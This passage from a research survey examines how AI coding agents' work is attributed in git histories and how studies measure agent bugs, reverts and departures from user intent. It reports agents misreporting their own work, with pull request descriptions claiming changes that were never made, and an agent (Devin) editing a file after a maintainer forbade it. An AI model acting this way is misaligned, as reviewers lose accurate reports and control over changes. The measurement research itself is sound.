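| A configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | Not tested | 92.0% |

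Each percentage comes from a small sample of 38 to 95 items. Some of the false matches on author names were people called Claude. The 92% for configuration files is the share that really were for the agent they were matched to, whether or not anyone used it.

Nobody knows how many agent commits the census missed. In the October 2025 data, it found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from the agent's own account. A study that relied on the account alone would have counted the other 822,000 as human work. This would distort any comparison of the bugs that agents and people introduce, such as the one attempted in the census.

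Some agents leave almost no trace in commits. In the December 2024 data, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for GitHub Copilot, but Copilot's name appeared in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Another 28,909 projects had a file for the Cursor editor, but no commits named it. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had a commit that named Claude. In the rest, the history does not show which commits Claude wrote, if any.

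Counting pull requests instead of commits gives very different results. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census of commits with AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but the census has only 843 Codex commits. Claude Code shows the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Codex works in the cloud, and developers often accept its pull requests with a squash merge, which combines the commits into one new commit and can drop the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly.

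The choice of source also affects what kind of work a study covers. Going by the labels in titles and commit messages, 45% of pull requests by Devin, an agent that appears in both datasets, added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of its commits. A study that looked for departures from intent only in pull requests would therefore include a larger share of requests for new features, where there is probably more room to misread what the user wants.

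Even a correct match doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code. In seven of 146 confirmed matches on commit messages (4.8%), a person had written the commit and merely listed an agent as co-author. The true share could be higher, because the researchers judged from the message and the project, without a record of who typed what. It is safer to treat a co-author line only as evidence that an agent took part.

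### Records that lead back to the conversation

Other tools record an agent's work as it happens, including Agent Blame (Varadarajan, 2026, *Agent Blame*), Git AI (Git AI, *Agent Blame. Track AI-code in your repos*), and Entire, which supplies the data for SWE-chat. The table compares these three with the traces that agents leave by themselves.

| Record | Where it is | What it covers | Does it lead to the conversation? |
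|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Author field of the commit | The whole commit | No |
| Co-author line | Commit message | The whole commit | No |
| Agent Blame | Git notes | Each added line | No |
| Git AI | Git notes | Each line | Yes, to the message |
| Entire | Commit message, with the log stored separately | The whole commit, with a count of the agent's lines | Yes, to the session |

The following descriptions of these three tools come from their makers and cover how the records are supposed to work, but not how often they are accurate.

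Agent Blame and Git AI both use git notes, which attach extra data to a commit without changing it. An ordinary copy of a repository may not include these notes, because teams have to share them explicitly or configure Git to do so.

When an agent edits a file, Agent Blame computes two hashes (short codes derived from the text) for each line the agent adds, one of which ignores whitespace. When the user commits, the tool looks for lines with matching hashes and records which agent and model wrote them.

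If the programmer in the export example had renamed `row` to `order` before committing C2, the line `if row.archived:` would no longer match, and Agent Blame would attribute it to the programmer. Varadarajan accepts such misses because labelling a person's work as an agent's would be worse. That is reasonable for code review, but it is a problem for studying departures from intent, because users are more likely to edit code that isn't what they wanted. The missing lines may therefore include many of the most interesting ones. The tool also records only added lines, so it can't trace a mistake in which the agent deleted something.

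Git AI relies on each agent to report the lines it wrote. Cunniffe's *Shipping Message-level Attribution* explains that the first version, from July 2025, recorded only the agent and the model. A later version linked lines to sessions, so if one session produced 10,000 lines, they all pointed to the same transcript. Since version 1.4.0, the tool has linked each line to the user's message, the model's reasoning and the tool calls behind it. Of the three tools, Git AI comes closest to supplying every link except the last.

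With each commit, Entire saves a checkpoint containing the prompts, transcript and tool calls that led to the commit. It adds the checkpoint's identifier to the commit message and stores this log away from the working branch. In an example from Entire's *Investigate Why Code Exists*, someone wants to know why an app opens its leaderboard directly. One command finds the commit that last changed the relevant line, and another shows the session and the original prompt.

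The commit in that example is labeled "MX", for mixed, because a person and an agent both contributed to it. Entire labels whole commits, so the label does not show which of them wrote the line. Entire labels a commit "HU", for human, if it has no agent data for that commit, so an agent's commit would also get this label if the recording had failed.

Entire's *Checkpoints* lists several ways this can happen. The user may have started the session before installing the hooks (small programs that run automatically when the agent or Git does something), or the hooks may not have run. The user can add a missing session later with a command, but this links the session to the latest commit, which may not be the one the session produced.

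The conversation may also be private. *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026) explains that a team can publish its code and keep the session data in a separate repository. A researcher could then find the identifier in the commit message but not read the request. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for attribution records, which would make data from different tools easier to combine but would not help with private or missing logs.

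### What merging does to the records

A rebase recreates a series of commits on top of a different version of the code and gives them new identifiers. Git notes are attached to the original commits, so a rebase or squash merge can leave the notes on commits that are no longer in the main history.

Git AI's makers say that it rewrites its notes after rebases, squashes and similar operations, so they are never lost. In their documentation, Entire's makers are more pessimistic about tracking individual lines, because people resolve conflicts by hand and merge on hosting sites, and software to repair the record would have to run everywhere the history changes. The two positions are compatible if Git AI works well on the computers where people have installed it. Agent Blame handles merges on GitHub by running a program there after each merge to find the agent's lines again by their content.

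Entire's identifier is in the commit message, which a rebase normally keeps. Scarlett says the link can also survive a squash merge, but Entire warns that GitLab's squash merges drop such identifiers by default. A project can prevent this by changing its commit message template.

The original commits can sometimes be recovered because GitHub keeps a record of the commits in a pull request. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) uses this record to match a squashed commit to the commits it replaced. If tracing leads to the squashed commit, the method can then find the original commit that changed the faulty lines. Bludau and Pretschner designed it to find bugs more precisely, but it could also recover an agent's name from the original commits.

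Suppose an agent commits C2 to a branch, the programmer adds another commit, and someone squashes the two. Line tracing would attribute everything to the squashed commit, while the original commits would show who committed which part. If the programmer had edited the agent's code before the agent committed it, only a record made during the session could separate the programmer's edits from the agent's code.

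### Blaming a commit, a pull request or a session

Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests*, tested whether a bug is easier to trace to a pull request than to a single commit, since a pull request is larger. They studied Mozilla, where developers group the commits for each task into a set. They added a field to Mozilla's bug tracker where developers and testers could name the earlier task that had caused a bug. This gave them 5,348 links between a set of commits that fixed a bug and a set that caused it.

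They ran SZZ on every commit in each fix and counted a set of commits as a candidate if it contained any commit SZZ returned. The original SZZ had a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.49. In the 1,586 cases where the fix and the cause were each a single commit, precision was 0.58 and recall was 0.47. The extra commits in a larger fix give SZZ more unrelated lines to trace, though bugs with one-commit fixes may also be simpler. R-SZZ, which chooses only the latest candidate, raised precision on the full data to 0.40 but cut recall to 0.38. Every variant missed the same 22% of the links.

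Bludau and Pretschner use pull requests to narrow down the answer. Their method ignores files that the fixing pull request did not really change, and looks for links between the fix and the pull requests under suspicion. They tested it on 300 fixes from six projects, leaving out the fixes on which all the methods agreed:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
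| PR-SZZ, all candidates | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| PR-SZZ, one candidate | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Using pull requests did not improve the overall score, but it produced a shorter list with fewer errors, which suits someone collecting examples in bulk. It helped more with finding fixes. PR-SZZ matched 62% of bug reports to a fixing commit, compared with 43% for the next best method.

Many commits have no pull request. When Petrulio and colleagues tried to adapt Rosa and colleagues' 1,930 fixes, they had to discard 1,680 because the fix or its cause was not part of a pull request. The same problem would affect much of Claude Code's work.

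It makes sense to trace a departure from intent to the smallest available commit, then look for the request behind that commit. With a cloud agent, one request often leads to one pull request, so the pull request's description or linked issue is a good place to start. With an interactive agent, the user might ask for a faster export, a new button and a spelling correction in the same session. If orders then went missing, tracing the problem only to the session would not show which request the agent had misread.

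### What SWE-chat can connect

SWE-chat is the best public example of linking commits to both the agent and the user's request. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and more than 54,000 checkpoints. Someone who traced a bug to one of the linked commits could read the conversation behind it.

Even here, a session may cover several commits and a commit may draw on several sessions, so Baumann and colleagues could match the committed lines unambiguously for only 47.7% of sessions. The sample is also narrow. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and about 69% used Claude Code.

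To work out how much of an agent's code survived, the researchers replayed its edits in order. After each tool call, they compared the file with its previous version and marked every line as either the agent's or already there. They then checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit, and calculated two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its own rewrites

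If an agent writes 90 lines, rewrites 10 of them and the user commits 60, efficiency is 60/100 = 60% and survival is 60/90 ≈ 67%. The 59.4% given earlier is efficiency, and survival was 65.4%. Users deleted 29.8% of what the agents wrote, the agents overwrote 8.1% themselves, and users edited most of the small remainder. Both rates cover only the sessions that matched cleanly.

Deleted code rarely reappeared in the commit. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not come back in any form, four came back with few changes, and the other four bore some resemblance to the committed code.

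But a user can discard code that did exactly what they asked for. They might ask for a temporary script to track down a bug, try two designs and keep one, or change their mind. Code can also survive when the agent misread the request, as the infinite scroll would have if the developer had committed it. Users kept more of the code when the agent wrote nearly all of it than when they shared the work (65.0% efficiency compared with 55.9%), but Baumann and colleagues cannot tell whether the code was better or the users checked it less.

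The dataset is probably missing some of the worst sessions. If a user abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit to include. This makes agents look more successful than they are and leaves out cases where the agent may have misunderstood the whole task.

Pushback is more relevant to a study of intent. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Not all of these cases involve a misread request, because the "correction" category includes users who supply missing information or change the requirements (e.g. "on second thought, skip the tests"), and failure reports include ordinary bugs. The model that assigned the labels also made mistakes, correctly separating pushback from everything else 79% of the time on 100 prompts labelled by experts.

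Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition and a second check, and found 16,118 episodes, or about 0.8 per session. If Claude Code's pushback rate applied to all of SWE-chat, that collection would average nearly six pushbacks per session. The two collections differ, and a single episode can involve several complaints, but the gap suggests that most pushback would not count as a verified departure.

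### Finding the turn where the agent went wrong

A record like Git AI's links an edit to the message that prompted it, but the agent may have gone wrong earlier. Suppose the programmer first asks the agent to speed up the export but keep the archived orders. The agent replies with a long plan that includes skipping archived orders. The programmer misses that step and types "go ahead", and the agent writes the two lines. The record would link the lines to "go ahead", which looks like approval. The broken instruction is in the first message, and the agent first departed from it in the plan.

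Agents also delegate work to subagents. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent did so at least once. If the main agent leaves out the part about archived orders when delegating, the subagent can follow its instructions perfectly and still write the wrong code. Cunniffe says Git AI can connect a subagent's costs to the message that started it, and finding this kind of mistake would require the same connection.

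Even with a complete log, the turn at fault can be hard to identify. In one SWE-chat session, an agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation even though the user corrected it several times. The first edit might have been a reasonable guess, while the later ones ignored an explicit correction. A label that marks only one turn as faulty would not record that difference.

A more detailed record of the edits would help. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a VS Code extension that saves a copy of the files after each burst of edits by Copilot, including edits that never reach a commit. Each copy includes a request identifier that researchers can match to the prompt. The tool saves edits before the user has reviewed them, so researchers have to infer rejections from later copies. In a trial with 18 students, it produced valid data for 16, but one group's record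 has a gap because the agent made its edits through the command line for half an hour.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether language models could find the faulty step automatically. It collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the earliest step where a correct action would have turned failure into success. The best results were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Current models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

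Starting from a later fix should also make the search easier, because the fix shows which lines were wrong and the attribution record shows when the agent wrote them. In the export example, a model would only have to read back from the edit to find where the archived orders dropped out of the plan. But Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everyone knows what success would have been, and a request like "speed up the export" doesn't specify that.

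## What history studies of agent-written code have found

Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether agents introduce more bugs than people. In the most careful comparison, agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days that people's did. A study that used SZZ, an error-prone method, found slightly fewer bugs from agents. A census of commits reported a far lower figure for agents, but its measure does not really count bugs. None of these studies had a record of what users had asked for.

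### Line tracing on agents' pull requests

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied SZZ to popular Python projects. They divided the time between a project's first and last agent pull requests into four equal periods. From each period they took equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, 2,275 of each in total. They treated a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word like "fix", "bug" or "crash". They traced the fixes with PyDriller, a tool for analysing Git histories, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one bug-introducing commit.

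Agents had a lower share of these pull requests in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021), where it was negligible (Cramér's V = 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1). One significant result out of four tests is weak evidence. The researchers also note that PyDriller's version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in Rosa and colleagues' test. If it did no better here, most of the commits it flagged were false positives. It is safest to conclude that the study found no clear difference.

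The share for agents also fell between the second and third periods. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents had improved or that reviewers had learned to check their work. But people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests before data collection ended in November 2025, which alone could produce a fall.

### The census ratio is not SZZ

Khosravani and Mockus report an "SZZ ratio" for three agents in their census, but they did not calculate it by tracing lines. For each bug fix by a person, they found the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had made it:

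ratio = share of human bug fixes that directly follow an agent's commit to the same file / agent's share of all commits in the project

The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The researchers take 1 as the value expected by chance, so these figures seem to favour the agents.

The previous commit to a file may have nothing to do with the bug. If somebody had corrected a spelling mistake elsewhere in the export file just before C4, this method would have picked that commit instead of C2.

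Khosravani and Mockus compared their method with line tracing on 357 pairs of bug fixes and files. The two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether a person or an agent had made the earlier commit. But line tracing attributed the commit to an agent in only 1.1% of the pairs, or about four, so a method that always attributed it to a person would also have agreed about 99% of the time.

A ratio of 1 is also the wrong value to expect by chance. Suppose people make the first 900 commits in a project, then an agent joins and makes half of the next 100. The agent has made 5% of all commits. If 40% of the human commits are bug fixes, people make 360 fixes before the agent arrives and 20 afterwards. Suppose half of those 20 follow an agent's commit to the same file, as they would if people and the agent worked on the same files at random. Then 10 of the 380 human fixes, or 2.6%, follow an agent's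 commit. Dividing that share by the agent's 5% share of commits gives a ratio of about 0.53.

The agent in this example writes code exactly as good as everyone else's. Its ratio is low because most of the human fixes date from before the project began using it. This assumes that the calculation covers a project's whole history, as the definition suggests.

Khosravani and Mockus call the ratio their weakest evidence on code quality. Their archive lacks 15% to 46% of the commits from the later period, so the commit they found was often not the actual previous commit.

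### Follow-up fixes that somebody checked

*Who Finishes the Job?* started from merged pull requests and looked for later repairs. It followed 6,774 agent pull requests, dated December 2024 to July 2025, from 891 GitHub projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks). Codex and Devin made more than two-thirds of these pull requests, and Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code made the rest. The study compared them with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the first half of 2025.

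A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it met four conditions:

- It was merged into the same project within the next 30 days.
- The AIDev dataset labelled it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one shared file was not boilerplate, such as a changelog.

The candidate fix could come from a person or an agent. The researchers dropped any pull request without a full 30 days of data after its merge, which left 4,505 written by agents. Of these, 1,032 (22.9%) had a candidate fix.

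Two of the researchers then read 50 pairs, each consisting of a merged pull request and its candidate fix. They saw the titles, descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files, and decided whether the later pull request fixed the specific change the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 of the 50. They used those 45 to develop instructions for a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which labelled the other 2,510 agent pairs and 2,206 human pairs. One researcher checked the model's labels on 100 new pairs, 50 from each group. The model had identified 30 fixes in each group, and the researcher confirmed 27 of the 30 in both.

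The check verified a fix for only 203 of the 4,505 agent pull requests (4.5%). It found no verified fix for about four out of five of those that the file-based conditions had flagged. Often, the later pull request had changed the same file for another reason.

The human data ended on June 28, 2025, so the researchers cut off both groups there to compare them:

| | Agents | People | Odds ratio within projects |
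|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 | |
| With a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% | 1.41 (95% interval 1.19 to 1.68) |
| With a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% | 1.62 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39) |

In absolute terms, this is about one extra fix for every 75 merges.

The 1.62 figure mostly reflects Devin and a very early Codex. Pull requests had to be merged by late May, about two weeks after Codex came out, to allow 30 days of follow-up before June 28. Cursor had only four merges in this comparison, and Copilot had no verified fixes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

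A verified fix shows that an earlier change needed repair, but as with C2 in the export example, this alone does not show that the change departed from the user's intent.

### Why the results differ

| | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Khosravani and Mockus | *Who Finishes the Job?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Pull requests | Commits | Pull requests |
| What counts as a fix | A keyword in the commit message | A keyword, in human commits only | A label, then a check of the content |
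| Link to the earlier change | Line tracing | Previous commit to the file | Shared file, then a check of the content |
| Time for a fix to appear | Varies | Varies | 30 days |

**Who made the fix.** This probably explains much of the gap between the census and *Who Finishes the Job?*, because the census leaves out bugs that agents fixed. Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' pull requests, 69.6% came from the same agent and only 27.4% from people. People made 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests. Counting only the human fixes would change the comparison roughly as follows:

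agents: 3.68% × 0.274 ≈ 1.0%

people: 2.34% × 0.891 ≈ 2.1%

Agents would then seem to need fixes about half as often as people, instead of about 1.6 times as often. The calculation is rough, because the 263 fixes cover a longer period than the 3.68% and the census covers different agents. Still, leaving out agents' own fixes can reverse the result. Khosravani and Mockus could test this, since they have already identified the agents' commits.

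**Errors in the links.** Wrong links tend to make two groups look more alike. Checking the candidate fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, for example, raised the odds ratio from 1.41 to 1.62. SZZ errors could therefore have hidden a moderate difference in the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues. They would not make a higher rate for agents look like a lower one unless SZZ made different errors for agents and people, which nobody has tested.

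A bug leads to a fix only after someone finds it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests from the same project and period, so bugs in both groups should have had similar time to be found. The 30-day limit is the same for both groups, but it excludes later fixes. If bugs introduced by people take longer to surface, the limit makes agents look worse by comparison.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a study of how long code lasts, gives a hint of this. It found that developers changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones in the first two weeks, but less often after that. The study covers all changes, not just fixes. Repeating the search for fixes with a longer time limit would settle the question, and more than a year of further history now exists.

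A large pull request has more chances to contain a bug than a small one. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample, agents' pull requests changed negligibly fewer files. The 1.62 figure does not adjust for size, although the researchers had the file counts to do so. Neither study gives a rate of bugs per line of code.

Keyword searches can misclassify agents' commits because agents write different commit messages from people. When Rahman and colleagues searched for "auth" to find security work, they also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. This raised the share of changes to agents' code classified as testing or security from 3.9% to 29.7%.

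A similar problem could arise if agents use the word "fix" for routine edits. But agents mostly repair their own code, so the extra "fixes" would tend to increase the number of bugs attributed to agents. They therefore cannot explain why Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found fewer bugs from agents.

Both studies of pull requests rely on the AIDev dataset to identify agents' work, but its labels are imperfect. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests that it attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive code changes in 67.1%, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had made all of them in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. The human group may also contain unmarked work by agents. Mixing the groups usually makes them look more similar, so the real difference could be larger than 1.62.

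**Task difficulty.** Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked most often on documentation, dependencies and tests. These changes are probably less likely to break a program than new features are, which would lower the agents' bug rate. Neither study of pull requests compares agents and people on the same type of task, though AIDev's labels would allow it. The labels would not show whether developers gave agents the easier tasks within each type.

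Differences between projects do not explain the higher odds for agents. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the odds ratio is 1.62 within projects and would be about 1.59 without grouping the pull requests by project. Agents and people may still work on different parts of the same project, which could affect the comparison.

### Reverts

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it seems a clear sign that somebody did not want that change. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot.

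Some of that range may reflect how the agents work. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports a median of one commit per merged pull request for Codex and four for Copilot. A pull request with a single commit cannot contain both a mistake and its reversal. This count will miss any mistakes that Codex corrects before committing, or that lead a user to start again with a new pull request.

Oukay and colleagues also read 500 reverting commits to find out why the changes were undone. The most common reasons were side effects and overengineering (22.33%), code that did not work correctly (22.13%), poor code quality (17.71%) and problems with dependencies (12.47%). Of these, overengineering is the closest to a departure from intent, because the agent built more than was needed. But the published summary combines it with side effects, which can be ordinary coding errors.

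In one pull request described by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Devin changed a file and the project's maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next version still contained some of the changes, so the maintainer replied, "you still edited the file, just revert the whole thing". The discussion shows that Devin did not fully carry out an explicit instruction, which the reverted lines alone would not show. A squash merge could remove even those lines from the main history.

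Comparisons of revert rates between agents and people are mixed. In the census by Khosravani and Mockus, people or agents later reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, the figures were 1.38% and 1.03%. These counts cover whole histories and do not include reasons. People also revert changes because they conflict with other work or because priorities have changed, so the counts cannot show which agent followed its instructions more closely.

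### Descriptions that do not match the code

An agent usually writes a description of its pull request, which gives its own account of what it did. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions with the code changes in 23,247 pull requests. Their score combines three checks:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

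The scope check compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file check determines whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests. The task check compares the wording with the type of task. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as mismatches.

On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. The researchers chose those 600 to cover the range of scores, so the error rates could differ in the full set. The 1.7% is safer to treat as a rough count than as an estimate of how often agents misdescribe their work.

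Gong and colleagues also read and classified 432 partial or complete mismatches. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it had placeholder or incomplete text.

A pull request description that claims changes missing from the code resembles the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues found in conversations, such as the one about the missing database column. But it may also be a plan for work the agent never finished. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 mismatches, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished.

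Work missing from the description could be something nobody requested, but it could equally be something the user asked for and the agent failed to mention.

A misread request is harder to detect. If a description says "pagination" but the code implements infinite scroll, the description might still pass all three checks, because the length, file types and task type could all fit.

Agents' descriptions of their changes do not seem worse than people's overall. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares the wording of descriptions with the code and finds a slightly closer match for agents. The comparison measures similarity in meaning, so it could miss a false claim about one file.

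### Rejected pull requests

Developers close many agent pull requests without merging them, but often for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests and sorted them by the evidence in the comments, tests and history:

| Reason for rejection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
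| Clear failure by the agent | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Clear failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections and 24.2% of Devin's. Someone who counted every rejection as the agent's mistake would therefore be wrong more often for Devin than for Codex, at least among rejections with a visible reason.

Peralta and colleagues counted a clear failure when checks or tests failed, or when a reviewer said the change did not work, so even the 35.7% does not measure departures from intent. If an agent builds the wrong feature but the code works, a developer may close the pull request without comment, and it would then fall among the cases with no visible reason.

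Other studies use different categories and report very different shares. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Developers merged 475 of them, compared with 516 of 567 human pull requests. Only 4.4% of the Claude Code rejections (about four pull requests) were for technical reasons. According to the summary of earlier work in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), pull requests in another hand-labelled sample were rejected mainly because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed.

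A merge does not show that the agent got everything right either. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. The agent revised its work after feedback in 28 of them, and a reviewer added commits in another 28, for a combined 15.4%. The usual problems were missing tests, settings for automated checks and the project's conventions.

A project's context file may contain rules about the things reviewers corrected, so some of the corrections probably reflect instructions the agent broke. Because reviewers made these corrections before merging, a search for later fixes would not find them. Review comments would be more useful where they exist, but in 79.1% of the merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues saw no feedback that led to a revision and no commits by reviewers.

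### Later modification

If developers rewrite code soon after it is added, they may never have wanted it. Rahman and colleagues tested whether these early rewrites are more common for agent-written code. They tracked each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

The main result is that developers changed agents' lines more slowly than human lines in the same project. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates of change, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), where a ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines.

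These figures weight every pull request equally. If every line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate, and the ratio is 0.91 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which is compatible with no difference. The type of task explains little of the result, since the ratio was still 0.87 when Rahman and colleagues compared pull requests of the same type in the same project.

This does not contradict the higher odds of a verified fix. Most changes to existing code are not bug fixes, and a fix can add a missing check without changing the original lines. Code could easily have slightly more bugs and still be rewritten less overall.

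Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that changed the lines. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. Improvements, new features, refactoring and documentation, counted as one group, made up 38.3% and 35.4%. This group would probably include a commit that replaced infinite scroll with page buttons, along with every ordinary improvement.

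Whether a file changes again also depends heavily on the file itself. A simple model that used only a file's size and recent changes predicted whether it would be modified later better than models that used the words in the file's code. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A file that changes often is likely to change again whether or not the agent understood the request, and an unwanted feature in a file that rarely changes can survive for years.

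## What the error rates imply for a label of departure

A study might label an agent's commit a departure from intent because a later fix traces back to it. About one such label in three would be right with a good tracing method and fairly generous assumptions, and about one in eight with the original SZZ.

### The chance that a label is right

For the label to be right, the fix must have repaired a real bug, and the tracing method must have found the commit that introduced it. An agent must also have written that commit, and the bug must reflect a departure rather than an ordinary coding error. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the precision of the label:

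precision = P(real fix) × P(right commit) × P(agent wrote it) × P(departure)

with Claude Code: 0.9 × 0.77 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

with the original SZZ: 0.9 × 0.28 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12

Only the second value in each line is a direct measurement, taken from the 79 Java fixes that Kondo and colleagues used to test both methods.

The 0.9 is an assumption, and it is too high for studies that find fixes by keyword. König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026), in *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, tested a search for words such as "fix", "bug" and "fail" on 34 Java projects where people had checked the bug reports. The search had a precision of 0.436, and the most precise of the seven language models they tried reached 0.634. Both figures may be too low, because a repair that nobody had linked to a bug report counted as a non-fix. If they are accurate, using them in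 place of 0.9 reduces the 0.33 to 0.16 for keywords and 0.23 for the model.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, a researcher confirmed 54 of 60 fixes (90%) that the study's language model had accepted. This figure covers the first two links together, because the study checked whether a pull request repaired the specific change an earlier one had introduced. It therefore doesn't directly support the 0.9, and multiplying it by a tracing precision would count the same errors twice. A study that checked pairs of pull requests this way could leave out the tracing figure, giving 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43.

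The 0.95 is also an assumption, though it is close to a measured figure. Khosravani and Mockus found that a person had written 4.8% of the commits whose messages actually named an agent. Some of their text matches did not refer to an agent, so about 0.86 would be more realistic for commits identified only by their messages.

Nobody has measured the last value, the share of agents' bugs that reflect a departure. Two earlier results give a rough idea. About 16% of the wrong claims in models' reasoning concerned the requirements, and just under half of the damaging episodes in Tang and colleagues' conversations were not ordinary coding errors. Neither result is about commits that needed a later fix, so it makes sense to try a wide range:

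| Share of bugs that are departures | Label precision with Claude Code | Label precision with the original SZZ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Better tracing would help less than knowing what the user asked for. A perfect tracing method would raise the precision only from 0.33 to 0.43, because half of the bugs it traced would still not be departures. If someone could read the requests and discard those bugs, the precision would rise to 0.66 with existing tracing methods.

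### Errors that are not independent

The multiplication is exact if each probability applies only to the cases that passed the earlier links. The available figures come from different samples, so multiplying them assumes that errors at different links are independent. If the errors are related, the four values (0.9, 0.77, 0.95 and 0.5) allow a precision anywhere from 0.12 to 0.50. The precision is 0.12 if no label has more than one error, because the error rates then add up to 0.88. It is 0.50 if all the other errors fall on labels that were already wrong because the bug was not a departure. With the original SZZ, the range is 0 to 0.28.

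Tracing errors are plausibly related to departures, which could raise or lower the precision. For example, unrequested code is easy to trace once somebody deletes it, so correctly traced commits may include more departures than average, which would raise the precision.

But a stricter test for bug fixes that raised the first value from 0.6 to 0.9 might lower the last one, because it would probably reject the pagination change and accept the repair of an ordinary crash.

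A label can also be correct when a link has failed. If a loose keyword search had wrongly accepted the pagination change as a bug fix, the label of departure would still have been correct. The multiplication leaves out such cases, so it slightly understates the precision.

### Departures that never get a label

A departure gets a label only if the user commits it, somebody notices it, somebody repairs it in a way that the study recognises as a fix, and the method traces that fix to the right commit. Here is a rough calculation:

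| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user commits the departure | 0.59 | Share of all agent code that users committed in SWE-chat |
| Somebody notices it | 0.50 | Assumed |
| The repair is recognisable as a fix | 0.64 | Recall of König and colleagues' most precise model |
| The method finds the right commit | 0.78 | Claude Code's recall |

recall = 0.59 × 0.50 × 0.64 × 0.78 ≈ 0.15

The keyword search found only 39.4% of the real fixes, which would reduce the result to 0.09. Using the original SZZ as well would lower it to about 0.08.

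Even 0.15 is probably too high. Users are more likely to throw away code they didn't want, so departures should reach commits less often than other agent code. The 0.64 comes from ordinary bug fixes, and using it here assumes that everyone who notices a departure repairs it. The calculation also assumes that the study recognises the agent's commits.

With the same model choosing the fixes, the label's precision is 0.23. Out of 1,000 departures, the study would correctly label about 150 and also produce nearly 500 wrong labels.

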